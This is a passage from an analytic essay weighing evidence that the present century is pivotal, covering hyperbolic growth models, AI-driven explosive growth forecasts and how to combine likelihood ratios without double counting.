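Roodman shows that the same thing can happen in a modern economy. Suppose one unit each of labour, machines, education and technology together produce one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four, output quadruples. It doubles once because there is twice as much labour, machinery and education, and again because better technology gets twice as much from them. People can then invest four times as much, which adds four units to each input. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. On the next round,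 each input rises from 6 to 42 and output rises 49-fold.

Most economists' models predict steady growth instead, but Roodman points out that this is only because they assume that some important input, usually technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If people can invest in every input, steady growth almost never occurs. History supports the assumption, however. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that output per person in the United States has grown by a remarkably steady 1.7% a year on average since 1820. The theory of accelerating growth therefore explains the last 10,000 years better than the last 200.

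### Fitting the curve to history

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students published the best-known fit in 1960. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that they used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, and HeadTopics' *Weltuntergang 2026* gives a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

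In the 1970s and 1980s the prediction was closer to the truth than many demographers' forecasts, and population only began to fall behind the curve around 1993. So a simple curve fitted 2,000 years of data and predicted the next 30 years well, but was wrong about the 30 after that. More recent curves could fail in the same way.

One such curve comes from another physicist, Yakovenko (2025), who refitted the population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. He found that growth was hyperbolic from about 1700 to 2000, on a path that would have reached infinity in 2030. That date is close to von Foerster's, but unlike von Foerster, Yakovenko finds that growth before 1700 was exponential for thousands of years and then sped up slowly. If the earlier pattern had continued, there would be only about 800 million people today, and the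 curve would not reach infinity until the year 3130. He thinks the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels caused the change.

The projection that growth will soon become infinite, which is used to support the hinge claim, depends entirely on the last three centuries. Nobody looking at the growth curve up to 1700 would have expected an explosion in our time.

Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That is probably too low, since the population has apparently passed it already, although his World Bank figures run slightly below those of the United Nations. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

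Roodman used economic output instead of population because he thinks it better measures how much people can innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people, each living on about $400 a year, produced $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion (in 1990 dollars). He also added random shocks to the equation to represent events such as the fall of Rome or the Black Death. The shocks change the timing so much that the economy explodes by 3000 BCE in one simulated history and hasn't done so by 5000 CE in others.

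Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In his model, starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes.

We shouldn't take the last number literally. It assumes the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10^69. Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990 it has been lower than the model predicts at each of the last four dates. Such runs of high and low results would be unlikely if the shocks were independent from one date to the next, as the model assumes.

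We can also check the date of 2047 against current growth. On a hyperbolic curve, the time left before infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. With B at 0.55, the world economy would have needed to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 to reach infinity 28 years later. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate with the same B moves the date to about 2070. That is still within this century, but it assumes that growth will start accelerating again immediately.

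Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run. When he added to his model natural resources that growth uses up, output exploded and then collapsed. A collapse could be as important for the long-run future as an explosion, so his reading gives some support to the time of perils story as well as the lock-in story.

### One long acceleration, or a few jumps

Hanson explains the same history differently. According to Roodman, Hanson's 2000 paper models the economy of the last 2 million years as a series of exponential growth modes. The growth rate stays constant for a long time and then jumps, as it did with farming and again with industry. Hanson extrapolated the pattern and suggested that in the next mode the economy would double in a matter of days.

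In Roodman's data, output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and six to seven times from 1820 to 2019. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as the farming era, it has about two left and would end around 2060 at recent growth rates. This rough calculation extrapolates from a single completed era, and the answer changes if we date the start of industrial growth to 1700 or 1870.

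Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks the data give little support to either picture. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE and concluded that they come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, the interval for the exponent that corresponds to B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are compatible both with no acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and with almost as much as Roodman estimates.

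In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, showed how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population in the year 1. If the population grew fivefold between then and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have risen 13,000-fold by the year 1. Yakovenko's curve implies a rise of only about 50-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if the population in the year 1 was larger than we think and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise before the year 1, which is close enough to Yakovenko's figure that the acceleration almost disappears. Christiano was inclined to accept that errors of this size are likely.

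He still preferred the idea of one long, uneven acceleration. A model with three separate growth modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is false, and growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Foragers couldn't accumulate much capital, for example, and farmers had to get nearly all their energy from plants and animals. He also thought the figures for 1500 to 1800 were poor and were distorted by the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

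Roodman agreed with much of this. He thought it quite plausible that growth comes in jumps, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are behind us. He also thought Garfinkel was wrong to test whether B is 1, because any value above 0 eventually leads to infinity. If growth does come in jumps, Hanson's version gives us as much reason to expect an enormous change as the smooth curve does.

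Both models allow a new acceleration this century, but the evidence for either model is too weak to make an acceleration likely. Christiano summed up the historical evidence as "maybe, maybe not", but considered even this a large change from the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He thought it was enough to dismiss the argument that this can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't. He looked at technology to decide whether an acceleration is actually coming.

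### Why the feedback weakened

Kremer's mechanism stopped working when people became richer and started having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026) dates the peak to 1963 and puts the rate below 1% by 2020. In the United States, where the economy has long been close to the technological frontier, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

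This matters more because ideas are becoming harder to find, as the rising cost of new drugs and faster chips shows. Suppose each doubling of technology takes three times as much research as the one before. If the number of researchers also triples between doublings, technology improves at a steady rate. If the number of researchers stops growing and the next doubling takes 30 years, the following two take 90 and 270 years. So growth slows if the population stays constant and could almost stop if it shrinks.

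The decline doesn't have to start as soon as the population peaks. Poor countries can still catch up with rich ones, and a larger share of their people can become researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. But poor countries can catch up only once, and the share of people who do research can't rise above 100%. In the conventional forecast, as Roodman describes it, growth settles at 2.5% a year or less this century. MacAskill cites work suggesting that growth could turn negative by the end of the century.

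Someone who believes that growth will accelerate again has to say what will replace population growth. People could have larger families or find ways to make their children better at research, but either would take decades to affect growth. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a new growth explosion.

### How AI could restart the feedback

AI could restore each step of Kremer's mechanism. More output pays for more computers, the computers do research, and the ideas they produce raise output again. A human researcher takes more than 20 years to bring up and educate, whereas a company can add an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips and electricity to run one.

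This effect would be hard to notice at first. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does 1, and that human research stays constant while AI research grows tenfold every year. Total research rises by 9% in the first year, 82% in the second and 450% in the third. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that once AI can match human researchers, a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. It estimates that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's.

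The example assumes that AI can do everything a researcher does. If it can't, the remaining human tasks hold back the rest, which is the bottleneck that Thorstad describes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that could be done with unlimited computing power:

maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others, from 0 (not at all) towards 1. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is close to 0, research output can be at most 10 times what people could produce alone. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times. A company can't exceed this limit by buying more computers until AI can do more of the tasks.

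Growth can therefore slow down in two ways. If AI systems become cheaper to run but learn no new tasks, people become the bottleneck. If they learn new tasks but don't become cheaper to run, there are too few automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability* likens efficiency improvements to population growth, because they let the same hardware support more AI researchers. In this sense, AI would provide the growing population that Kremer's mechanism needs.

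Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but sceptics such as Thorstad doubt that it will.

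AI could also raise growth without doing any research. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed the literature, conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. At present, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If a set of machines could build a copy of itself in two years, output could double every two years without any new ideas. Trammell and Korinek are less sure that AI would transform the economy if it only did research.

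*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research institute Forethought, estimates how likely each part of the feedback is to sustain an acceleration in AI progress by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for building more chips. If these were independent, the chance that all three fail would be only 3.5%. But all three depend on how fast ideas become harder to find and on whether human tasks become bottlenecks, so if one fails the others are more likely to fail too.

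The sources for these arguments are not independent either. Forethought's piece relies on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-wrote the paper with Davidson. Anton Korinek co-wrote both that paper and the review with Trammell.

All of these results depend on AI being able to do most of researchers' work, which it can't do yet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) forecasts that AI will take over most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, but stresses that the consequences are very uncertain. The main evidence for this forecast is measured AI progress, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

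### What AI has done for productivity so far

If AI were already restarting the feedback, we would eventually see it in the growth of output per hour of work. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes three possibilities, each named after an older invention. The light bulb raised productivity while people were installing it, but once every workplace had one, productivity stayed at the higher level and its growth returned to normal. The electric dynamo led to many further inventions, including new factory layouts, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope made research itself more efficient, which can raise the growth rate for a long time.

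Only an effect like the microscope's could restart the feedback that Kremer described. Baily and colleagues find substantial evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, and expect it to raise productivity. But they based this on the kinds of work AI can do and how widely people use it, because in September 2025 there was very little evidence of an effect on the whole economy.

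Studies of individual workers show clear productivity gains from AI. In one, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task almost 56% faster, and in another, call-centre workers became 14% more productive. Gains across whole firms are harder to find. Baily and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of the firms that used generative AI saw no tangible effect on overall profits.

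The productivity figures so far are weak evidence against a coming acceleration, because we should expect a slow start whether or not growth later accelerates. Businesses have usually taken decades to reorganise around a new technology, so we would expect little effect this soon even if AI turns out to be as important as electricity. And in the example of AI researchers that multiply tenfold every year, total research grew by only 9% in the year before it took off.

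### The ratio for a new acceleration

The long record of acceleration is not by itself evidence that our century is the hinge of history, because people living 1,000 years from now will have the same ancient history and could fit the same curves to it. The record bears on our century only because some of the curves predict that growth will accelerate again soon. With population levelling off, this prediction amounts to the claim that AI will soon do the work of researchers, which is close to what Karnofsky means by transformative AI. So the curves and the measurements of AI progress are evidence for the same event.

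We can therefore reuse the figures from the AI calculation, in which the event happens in 90% of pivotal fast-technology centuries and 15% of the others. Suppose also that people would see a growth record like ours in 60% of the centuries in which the event is coming and in 40% of the rest. The gap is small because a one-off industrial revolution explains the record about as well, and because since 1990 growth has been slower than the curves predict. The probability of our record is then 0.58 in a pivotal century and 0.43 in the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.35.

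The ratio is even lower for someone who has already counted AI progress, because she thinks the event is fairly likely. The table shows both ratios for three views of the growth record. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Record like ours if the event is coming | Record like ours if it isn't | Ratio for the record alone | Ratio after counting AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
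| 60% | 40% | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The first row suits someone who trusts Roodman's curve. The last suits someone who thinks the slowdown since the 1960s is the most informative part of the record, and there the growth evidence counts slightly against the claim that our century is pivotal. Better archaeological data could move someone from one row to another, but even in the most favourable row, the growth evidence adds little once we know about AI progress.

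A person who has already accounted for the fast-technology era might put the chance that our time is pivotal at 1 in 1,000. On the middle row, she should raise it to about 1 in 740, or to about 1 in 890 if she has also counted AI progress. If she started at 10%, she would move to 13%, or to 11% if she had also counted AI progress.

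## Finding the common causes and combining the evidence

The working likelihood ratios are 4 for AI progress, 2 for biotechnology risk and about 1.35 for the long record of accelerating growth. All three compare a pivotal century with other centuries of the fast-technology era, so they leave out the strongest evidence, which is that we live in that era. To combine the ratios, we have to know which of these facts cause the others.

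A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Three groups of arrows matter here:

- Fast technological change leads to AI progress, dangerous biotechnology and fast economic growth.
- AI progress raises biological risk and is the main reason to forecast faster growth.
- A small group of writers influenced how people judge all of these facts.

To test an arrow, we can imagine that the cause had been absent and ask whether the effect would still have appeared.

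### Fast technological change as the common cause

The first group of arrows easily passes the test, because nobody would have computers or synthetic DNA if technology had stopped improving in 1900. MacAskill explains that when technology improves quickly, people move faster through the space of possible inventions, so they are more likely to come upon a critical one.

Suppose that 1,000 important inventions remain, including powerful AI and engineered pathogens. If people make 10 of them in a century, in random order, they have a 1% chance of making any particular one and about a 1 in 11,000 chance of making both AI and pathogens. If they make 100, the chances are 10% and about 1%. Making both in one century therefore suggests that technology is advancing quickly. But once we know that people are making 100 inventions in the century, learning that AI is one of them leaves the chance of engineered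 pathogens at about 10%.

Carl Shulman made a similar point about lock-in in a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He thinks the chance of lock-in depends more on "technological levels than calendar years". It rises as people approach the tools that could make some state of the world permanent, then falls because extinction or lock-in has probably already happened. In his example, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance that neither has happened is 37% after 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. On this view, a century is likely to be pivotal because of its level of technology, and AI and dangerous biology are two signs that we are near the critical level.

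Economic growth is how we measure fast technological change, which is the common cause of AI progress and biotechnology risk. Fast growth is therefore a direct observation of that cause, not a third separate piece of evidence alongside AI and biotechnology.

Fast technological progress, the common cause, doesn't fully explain AI progress and biotechnology risk. Technology improved quickly throughout the last 250 years, but most of that time passed without advanced AI or engineered pathogens. So AI progress still has a ratio of 4, and biotechnology a ratio of 2, for someone who already knows that we live in the fast-technology era. If every fast century produced both, neither would add any evidence.

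The same test can be applied to MacAskill's own list of general reasons to think that our time is influential. In the 2019 post he gives five:

- We live early in history.
- Growth is unusually fast.
- The growth trend points to a peak fairly soon.
- People on one planet can easily communicate and cooperate.
- A species on one planet is easier to wipe out.

The one-planet arguments overlap heavily with the argument from fast growth. MacAskill thinks we may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, while growth at anything like today's rate must end within 10,000 years. If people stay on one planet for the whole fast-growth era, both one-planet arguments apply equally to every century of that era, so anyone who has already counted fast growth should give each of them a ratio of 1.

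### AI as a cause of the other two

If the AI systems of recent years didn't exist, specialists would put biological risk much lower in the scenarios where AI is a serious help. So biotechnology has a ratio of only 1.5, rather than 2, for someone who has already counted AI progress. AI may also have a broader effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI produces a century of technological progress in a decade, people will face a century's worth of challenges in that decade.

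MacAskill, who co-wrote it, asked listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to imagine that the technology of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in ten years. Satellites, biological weapons and the hydrogen bomb would have appeared in that decade. The Manhattan Project would have begun three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day. A close call with nuclear weapons would have happened every year, but human decisions and institutions would not have sped up to match.

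He doesn't expect every field to speed up equally. Computational biology could advance very quickly, but new drugs would still have to go through human trials. This could make biological risk worse, since designing a pathogen on a computer could take much less time than testing a vaccine against it. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion should therefore treat most *future* biological risk as a consequence of AI. The signs that don't depend on AI, such as cheap DNA synthesis and the warnings about mirror bacteria, keep their ratio of 1.5 because they have already appeared.

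The growth record and the forecasts of AI-driven growth also share a model. In a comment on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a LessWrong essay, a reader argues that the historical data matter mainly because they support the idea that population and technology drive each other's growth. Economists use the same idea to predict that AI would transform growth. The reader concludes that the data are strong evidence for such a transformation. But if the idea is wrong, neither the historical curves nor the economic models of AI are good evidence for it.

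Karnofsky considered this possibility in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. If better data showed that growth had not been accelerating for thousands of years, he would still expect AI to cause explosive growth, because most standard growth models imply that it would if it automated both research and production. His case would only be "some amount weaker". He would also fall back on Hanson's picture of history as a series of jumps. Even if the next growth mode doubled the economy only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, it would end after forty years, with the economy about a million times larger. His willingness to do without the long growth record fits its small ratio of 1.1 once we have counted AI progress.

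Growth also contributes to AI progress, because a richer world can pay for more chips. In the interview, MacAskill gave one reason to think that the next five or ten years are special: spending on AI is rising from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. So AI progress can distinguish our century from other fast-growth centuries, which the growth rate alone can't do.

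### The people behind the arguments

Many of the arguments come from people who know and fund one another. Roodman wrote his growth model for Open Philanthropy, and Tom Davidson followed in 2021 with a report on whether AI could cause explosive growth. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky looks at the burden of proof for his forecasts from four main angles. He discloses that the reports behind three of those angles came from Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive.

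In the acknowledgements to *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky claims almost no originality. He traces much of his thinking to Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and calls the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky very influential. He also thanks a team at Open Philanthropy that included Davidson, Roodman, Ajeya Cotra and Nick Beckstead. Amodei now runs Anthropic, whose internal data are among the best evidence that AI is speeding up research, and Cotra now works at METR, which assessed those data.

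MacAskill, the main sceptic, drew on the same people. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he also disclaims originality and names Ord, Beckstead and several others as influences, "especially" Karnofsky and Shulman.

None of this shows that any of the arguments is wrong. MacAskill and Karnofsky learned from the same people and came to opposite conclusions, so the group didn't impose a single view. The reports that Open Philanthropy funded weren't all favourable either. One estimated a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, far below Karnofsky's two-thirds, and Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible.

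Shared authorship is still a reason to look for shared mistakes. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel notes that longtermists usually treat Kremer's claim about accelerating growth as evidence that growth will accelerate further. Few seem to have checked the ancient population figures behind the claim, which Garfinkel traced to one speculative paragraph. Garfinkel, who is close to the group, found the weakness, but until then everyone who cited the claim was relying on that paragraph.

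Suppose a shared mistake creates a 10% chance that people who think this way would see AI and biotechnology as they do now even if the real signs were absent. Both signs would then seem to be present in 67.6% of pivotal fast-technology centuries, instead of 64%, and in 17.2% of the others, instead of 8%. Their joint ratio would fall from 8 to about 3.9. If AI and biotechnology had separate 10% chances of error, the ratio would be about 5.2. These figures are illustrative, but a shared error that could create all the evidence at once, as this one could, always weakens that evidence more than separate errors of the same size.

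A group can also share the mistake of choosing its evidence after the fact. MacAskill mentions the Foresight Institute, a group of futurists who focused on nanotechnology in the late 1980s. If people are ready to be alarmed by any of ten technologies, and each has an independent 20% chance of looking alarming in an ordinary fast century, then at least two will look alarming in 62% of such centuries. Seeing two alarming technologies now would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6. If people had named those two in advance, the chance that both would look alarming in such a century would be only 4%.

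### The case for partial independence

Shulman's history suggests that people did identify both AI and biotechnology as risks in advance. He lists scientists who feared engineered plagues in the early twentieth century, and the computing pioneers Alan Turing, John von Neumann, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, who discussed machine intelligence and global disaster. MacAskill had written that a few decades ago an altruist would not have thought of either risk. He replied to Shulman that this claim was too strong and "probably just wrong", though he still doubted that he would have picked AI as the most important risk if he had lived in the 1950s.

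The data also come from different sources. METR times professionals on software tasks, geneticists record the price of sequencing, and economic historians estimate ancient populations from censuses and archaeology. An error in the estimated population of the Roman Empire can't affect METR's timings. The people who warned about mirror bacteria were mostly biologists, who didn't need Karnofsky's essays or Kremer's model to reach their conclusion.

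The mechanisms differ too. AI could matter by taking over research or by fixing the goals of whoever controls it, while a pathogen could matter by killing everyone. This seems to be the best reason to treat them as separate evidence, but the combined evidence is still weaker than multiplying their likelihood ratios would suggest. If a century is pivotal only because of AI, the fact that it also has dangerous biotechnology is a coincidence, and the same is true of AI progress in a century that is pivotal only because of biotechnology. Multiplying the ratios is justified only to the extent that the same centuries tend to be pivotal through both.

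### Multiplying along the graph

We can combine the evidence in the order of the causes. The model gives the fast-technology era a probability of 0.9 in a pivotal century and 0.01 in any other, a ratio of 90. This is close to the ratio of 100 from MacAskill's argument about growth, so we can use 90 for fast growth. AI progress multiplies this by 4 and biotechnology by 2, which makes 720. This raises MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 0.7%.

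If we compare each development with the whole of history, we get ratios that we can't multiply together. Suppose that AI progress and biological danger like ours can appear only in a fast-technology era. AI progress then appears in 72% of pivotal centuries (0.9 × 0.8) and 0.2% of the others (0.01 × 0.2), a ratio of 360. The same calculation gives 180 for biotechnology. Both ratios are correct on their own, but each already includes the factor of 90 for fast growth. Multiplying them by each other and by that 90 counts it three times and gives 5.8 million, which would raise the prior of 1 in 100,000 to 98%.

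That answer is 8,100 (90 × 90) times too large because it counts the fast-technology era three times instead of once. The error doesn't depend on the ratios for AI and biotechnology. If the era's ratio were 9, the answer would be 81 times too large.

AI progress and biological danger add even less if they support separate routes to a pivotal century. Suppose that half of all pivotal centuries are pivotal through AI and half through biology. Suppose also that AI progress has a ratio of 4 for the AI route and 1 for the biology route, and that biological danger has a ratio of 2 for the biology route and 1 for the AI route. By the rule for separate routes, the joint ratio is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3. If a tenth of pivotal centuries were pivotal through both, and the rest were split evenly, the joint ratio would be 3.5.

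| How we count the evidence | Joint ratio | Result from a prior of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth only | 90 | 0.09% |
| Fast growth and AI progress | 360 | 0.36% |
| Fast growth, AI progress and biotechnology | 720 | 0.7% |
| The same, but with 1.5 for biotechnology and 1.1 for the long growth record | 594 | 0.6% |
| Fast growth, with AI and biotechnology as separate routes | 270 | 0.27% |
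| Three ratios measured against all of history and multiplied | 5.8 million | 98% |

Averaging the routes is probably too strict, because AI is relevant to more than one of them. Ord attributes almost two-thirds of this century's existential risk to AI whose goals conflict with ours, so AI progress is evidence for the time of perils as well as for lock-in. The figure of 4 also came from assuming that transformative AI arrives in 90% of pivotal centuries, so only 10% are pivotal without it. But multiplying by the full 2 for biotechnology counts some of AI's effect twice. A joint ratio between 3 and 6 for AI and biotechnology seems reasonable.

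In every row but the last, fast growth provides most of the evidence. Its ratio is also the least certain. On the most favourable assumptions about growth, it is about 5,000 instead of 90. A ratio of 5,000 raises MacAskill's prior to about 1 in 20, and multiplying the odds by 8 for AI and biotechnology then gives a probability of about 30%.

### MacAskill's single ratio

MacAskill avoids double counting by treating all the evidence as one item. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he supposes that if we live at the hinge of history, we would certainly have what looks like evidence for it. He then asks how likely people who don't live at the hinge would be to have such evidence. If it appeared in only one of the last hundred centuries, that probability would be 1%, and the likelihood ratio would be 100.

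He thinks even this is generous to the hinge claim. People could have thought their own time was decisive when Moses, Buddha or Muhammad lived, or during the Reformation, the industrial revolution or the world wars. If ten of the last hundred centuries looked like that to the people living in them, the ratio would be 10, and the prior of 1 in 100,000 would rise only to 1 in 10,000. With a ratio of 100, it would rise to 1 in 1,000.

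This method can't count anything twice, but it treats very different kinds of evidence as if they were the same. Luther's followers had no statistics showing that growth was too fast to last, and people in most future centuries won't have them either. The 1% is a good estimate of how often people feel that they live at a decisive moment, but it doesn't measure how rare fast growth is. So a cap of 100 is sensible for our informal judgements about AI and biotechnology, but too low for all the evidence together.

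MacAskill seems to allow for this. In a footnote to the same post, he puts the probability of the hinge hypothesis at something like 0.1% to 1% after accounting for the general arguments about growth, earliness and life on a single planet. Reaching that range from his prior takes a ratio of about 100 to 1,000, so its upper end is ten times what his single ratio would allow. He adds that the range feels "very made-up and very unstable".

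Both combined results, 0.27% and 0.7%, fall inside his range. This is weak confirmation at best, because they start from his prior and use a ratio for fast growth similar to his.

By the time of his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years. He would need a further ratio of between 11 and 111 to move from his earlier range to 10%. AI progress gives a ratio of 8.3 under the most favourable assumptions in the table of AI ratios, and could never give more than 10, so it can't account for that change by itself.

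He gave another reason, however. In 2017 he had expected the stable trends of the past century to continue, while others reasoned from how particular technologies work. He had since been comparing the two approaches informally, and reasoning from the technologies had better predicted the spread of Covid-19, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. If that is right, such reasoning is less likely to mislead us than he had thought, and the cap on the likelihood ratio is higher. For example, a 0.1% chance of error would allow a ratio of 1,000 instead of 100.

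This evidence about method is new but limited. MacAskill said that he wished he had kept a more formal score, and that superforecasters don't share many of his present views. All four successes were predictions about trends over a few years, so none tested whether anyone can tell which century matters most. Someone who has already counted AI progress should be careful not to count MacAskill's change of mind as separate evidence, since he changed it mostly because of AI progress.

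### The growth inside Ord's prior

Ord counts lives instead of centuries, so population growth has already raised his prior a hundredfold, to 1 in 20. The ratio of 90 comes largely from the same growth, since growth in world output before 1800 was mostly population growth, as Roodman notes in his report for Open Philanthropy.

Counting lives also amounts to assuming that each life brings the same small chance of a decisive event, so centuries with more people are more likely to contain one. Kremer's model similarly gives each person the same small chance of having a useful idea. So someone who uses Ord's prior has already assumed that decisive events come faster when there are more people to cause them.

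The table combines each prior with the evidence. The rows with a ratio of 720 include fast growth, and the others don't.

| Prior | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, counting lives (1 in 20) | 3, for AI and biotechnology as separate routes | 14% |
| Ord, counting lives (1 in 20) | 8, for AI and biotechnology | 30% |
| Ord, counting lives (1 in 20) | 720, which counts growth again | 97% |
| Ord, counting centuries (1 in 2,000) | 720, which counts growth once | 26% |

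We can count growth in the prior or in the evidence, and the results are similar (30% and 26%). They are this close partly by luck, because the 90 is an illustrative figure, but we should expect rough agreement wherever we count the same fact, as long as we count it only once. The third row counts growth in both places, which raises the probability to near certainty.

Another commenter on the 2019 post suggested counting years lived instead of lives, which gives a prior of between 1 in 7 and 1 in 14. People now live longer than their ancestors did, and much of that difference comes from modern technology, so this prior already reflects even more of the effect of fast technology. With a likelihood ratio of 8 for AI and biotechnology, the probability rises to between 38% and 57%.

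MacAskill and Ord came close to agreeing that it is a matter of classification whether a fact belongs in the prior or counts as evidence. In his reply, MacAskill said that the smallness of today's population and our place early in civilisation would outweigh his choice of prior in some models. He treated these facts as arguments, but would understand if someone "wanted to characterise that as prior-setting instead". He was firmer in a footnote to the later paper, writing that such reasons shouldn't be part of one's fundamental prior. Either choice is defensible as long as we count each fact only once.

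The choice doesn't remove the whole disagreement. With a ratio of 720, MacAskill's prior gives 0.7% and Ord's prior, counted in centuries, gives 26%. The remaining disagreement comes from whether we spread the probability of the hinge evenly over a vast future or expect the hinge to come early.

Population growth also counts against MacAskill's full claim, which is about how much each person can do, because a larger population leaves less influence for each. He gives the example of the seventeenth century, which had about a fifth as many people as the twentieth, so an altruist might have been able to do more then even if the twentieth century mattered more overall. Shulman adds that each person achieves less as more people work on a problem, and he thinks 1960 may have been a much better time than now to found the fields that study these risks. This matters less for present pivotality, but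 anyone who wants to show that people alive now are the most influential should give growth a ratio below 90.

### Growth and the burden of proof in Karnofsky's essays

Karnofsky also has to decide where to count growth. He claims there is a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century, and asks how high the burden of proof should be. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, and giving each an equal chance makes the prior for any one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, that prior is below 1 in 10 million.

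He then argues that the prior should be much higher because we live so early, and because people went from the first civilisations to computers and spacecraft in only 10,000 years. He thinks a 10% chance that people will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next 100 centuries seems reasonable. That averages 1 in 1,000 per century, which he says is still about 100 times too low to support his claim.

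Karnofsky next gives more reasons to think this century is unusual. One is that the economy can't grow at its present rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. This barely raises the figure of 1 in 1,000, which already covers only the next 100 centuries. If the launch must come while growth is fast, we divide the 10% among 80 centuries instead of 100, and the figure rises to 1 in 800. It would rise more if growth had to slow sooner, reaching 1 in 100 if growth could last only ten more centuries.

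A reader who missed this overlap could easily reach Karnofsky's conclusion by mistake. She might start from 1 in 1,000, multiply the odds by 90 for fast growth and by 4 for AI progress, and get 26%, which is within his range. If she counted growth only once, she would get 0.4%.

Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI this century at about two-thirds. If it comes, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives his estimate of at least about 17%. The growth rate isn't one of the factors, so this calculation doesn't count it twice.

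He uses the growth record mainly to answer the objection that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries and doesn't change as fast as his forecasts require. He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, so steady growth may be a pause. Suppose someone accepts the objection and cuts her odds of transformative AI to a quarter of what they were. If the longer record then persuades her that the objection was mistaken, she should multiply her odds by 4 to restore them. Someone who never made the cut shouldn't multiply by 4, because that would treat the answer to an objection as positive evidence.

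Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, as Karnofsky quotes it, concludes only that economic considerations "don't provide a good reason to dismiss" the possibility of transformative AI this century. Karnofsky likewise presents Roodman's projection as a perspective on the burden of proof, not as his main forecast.

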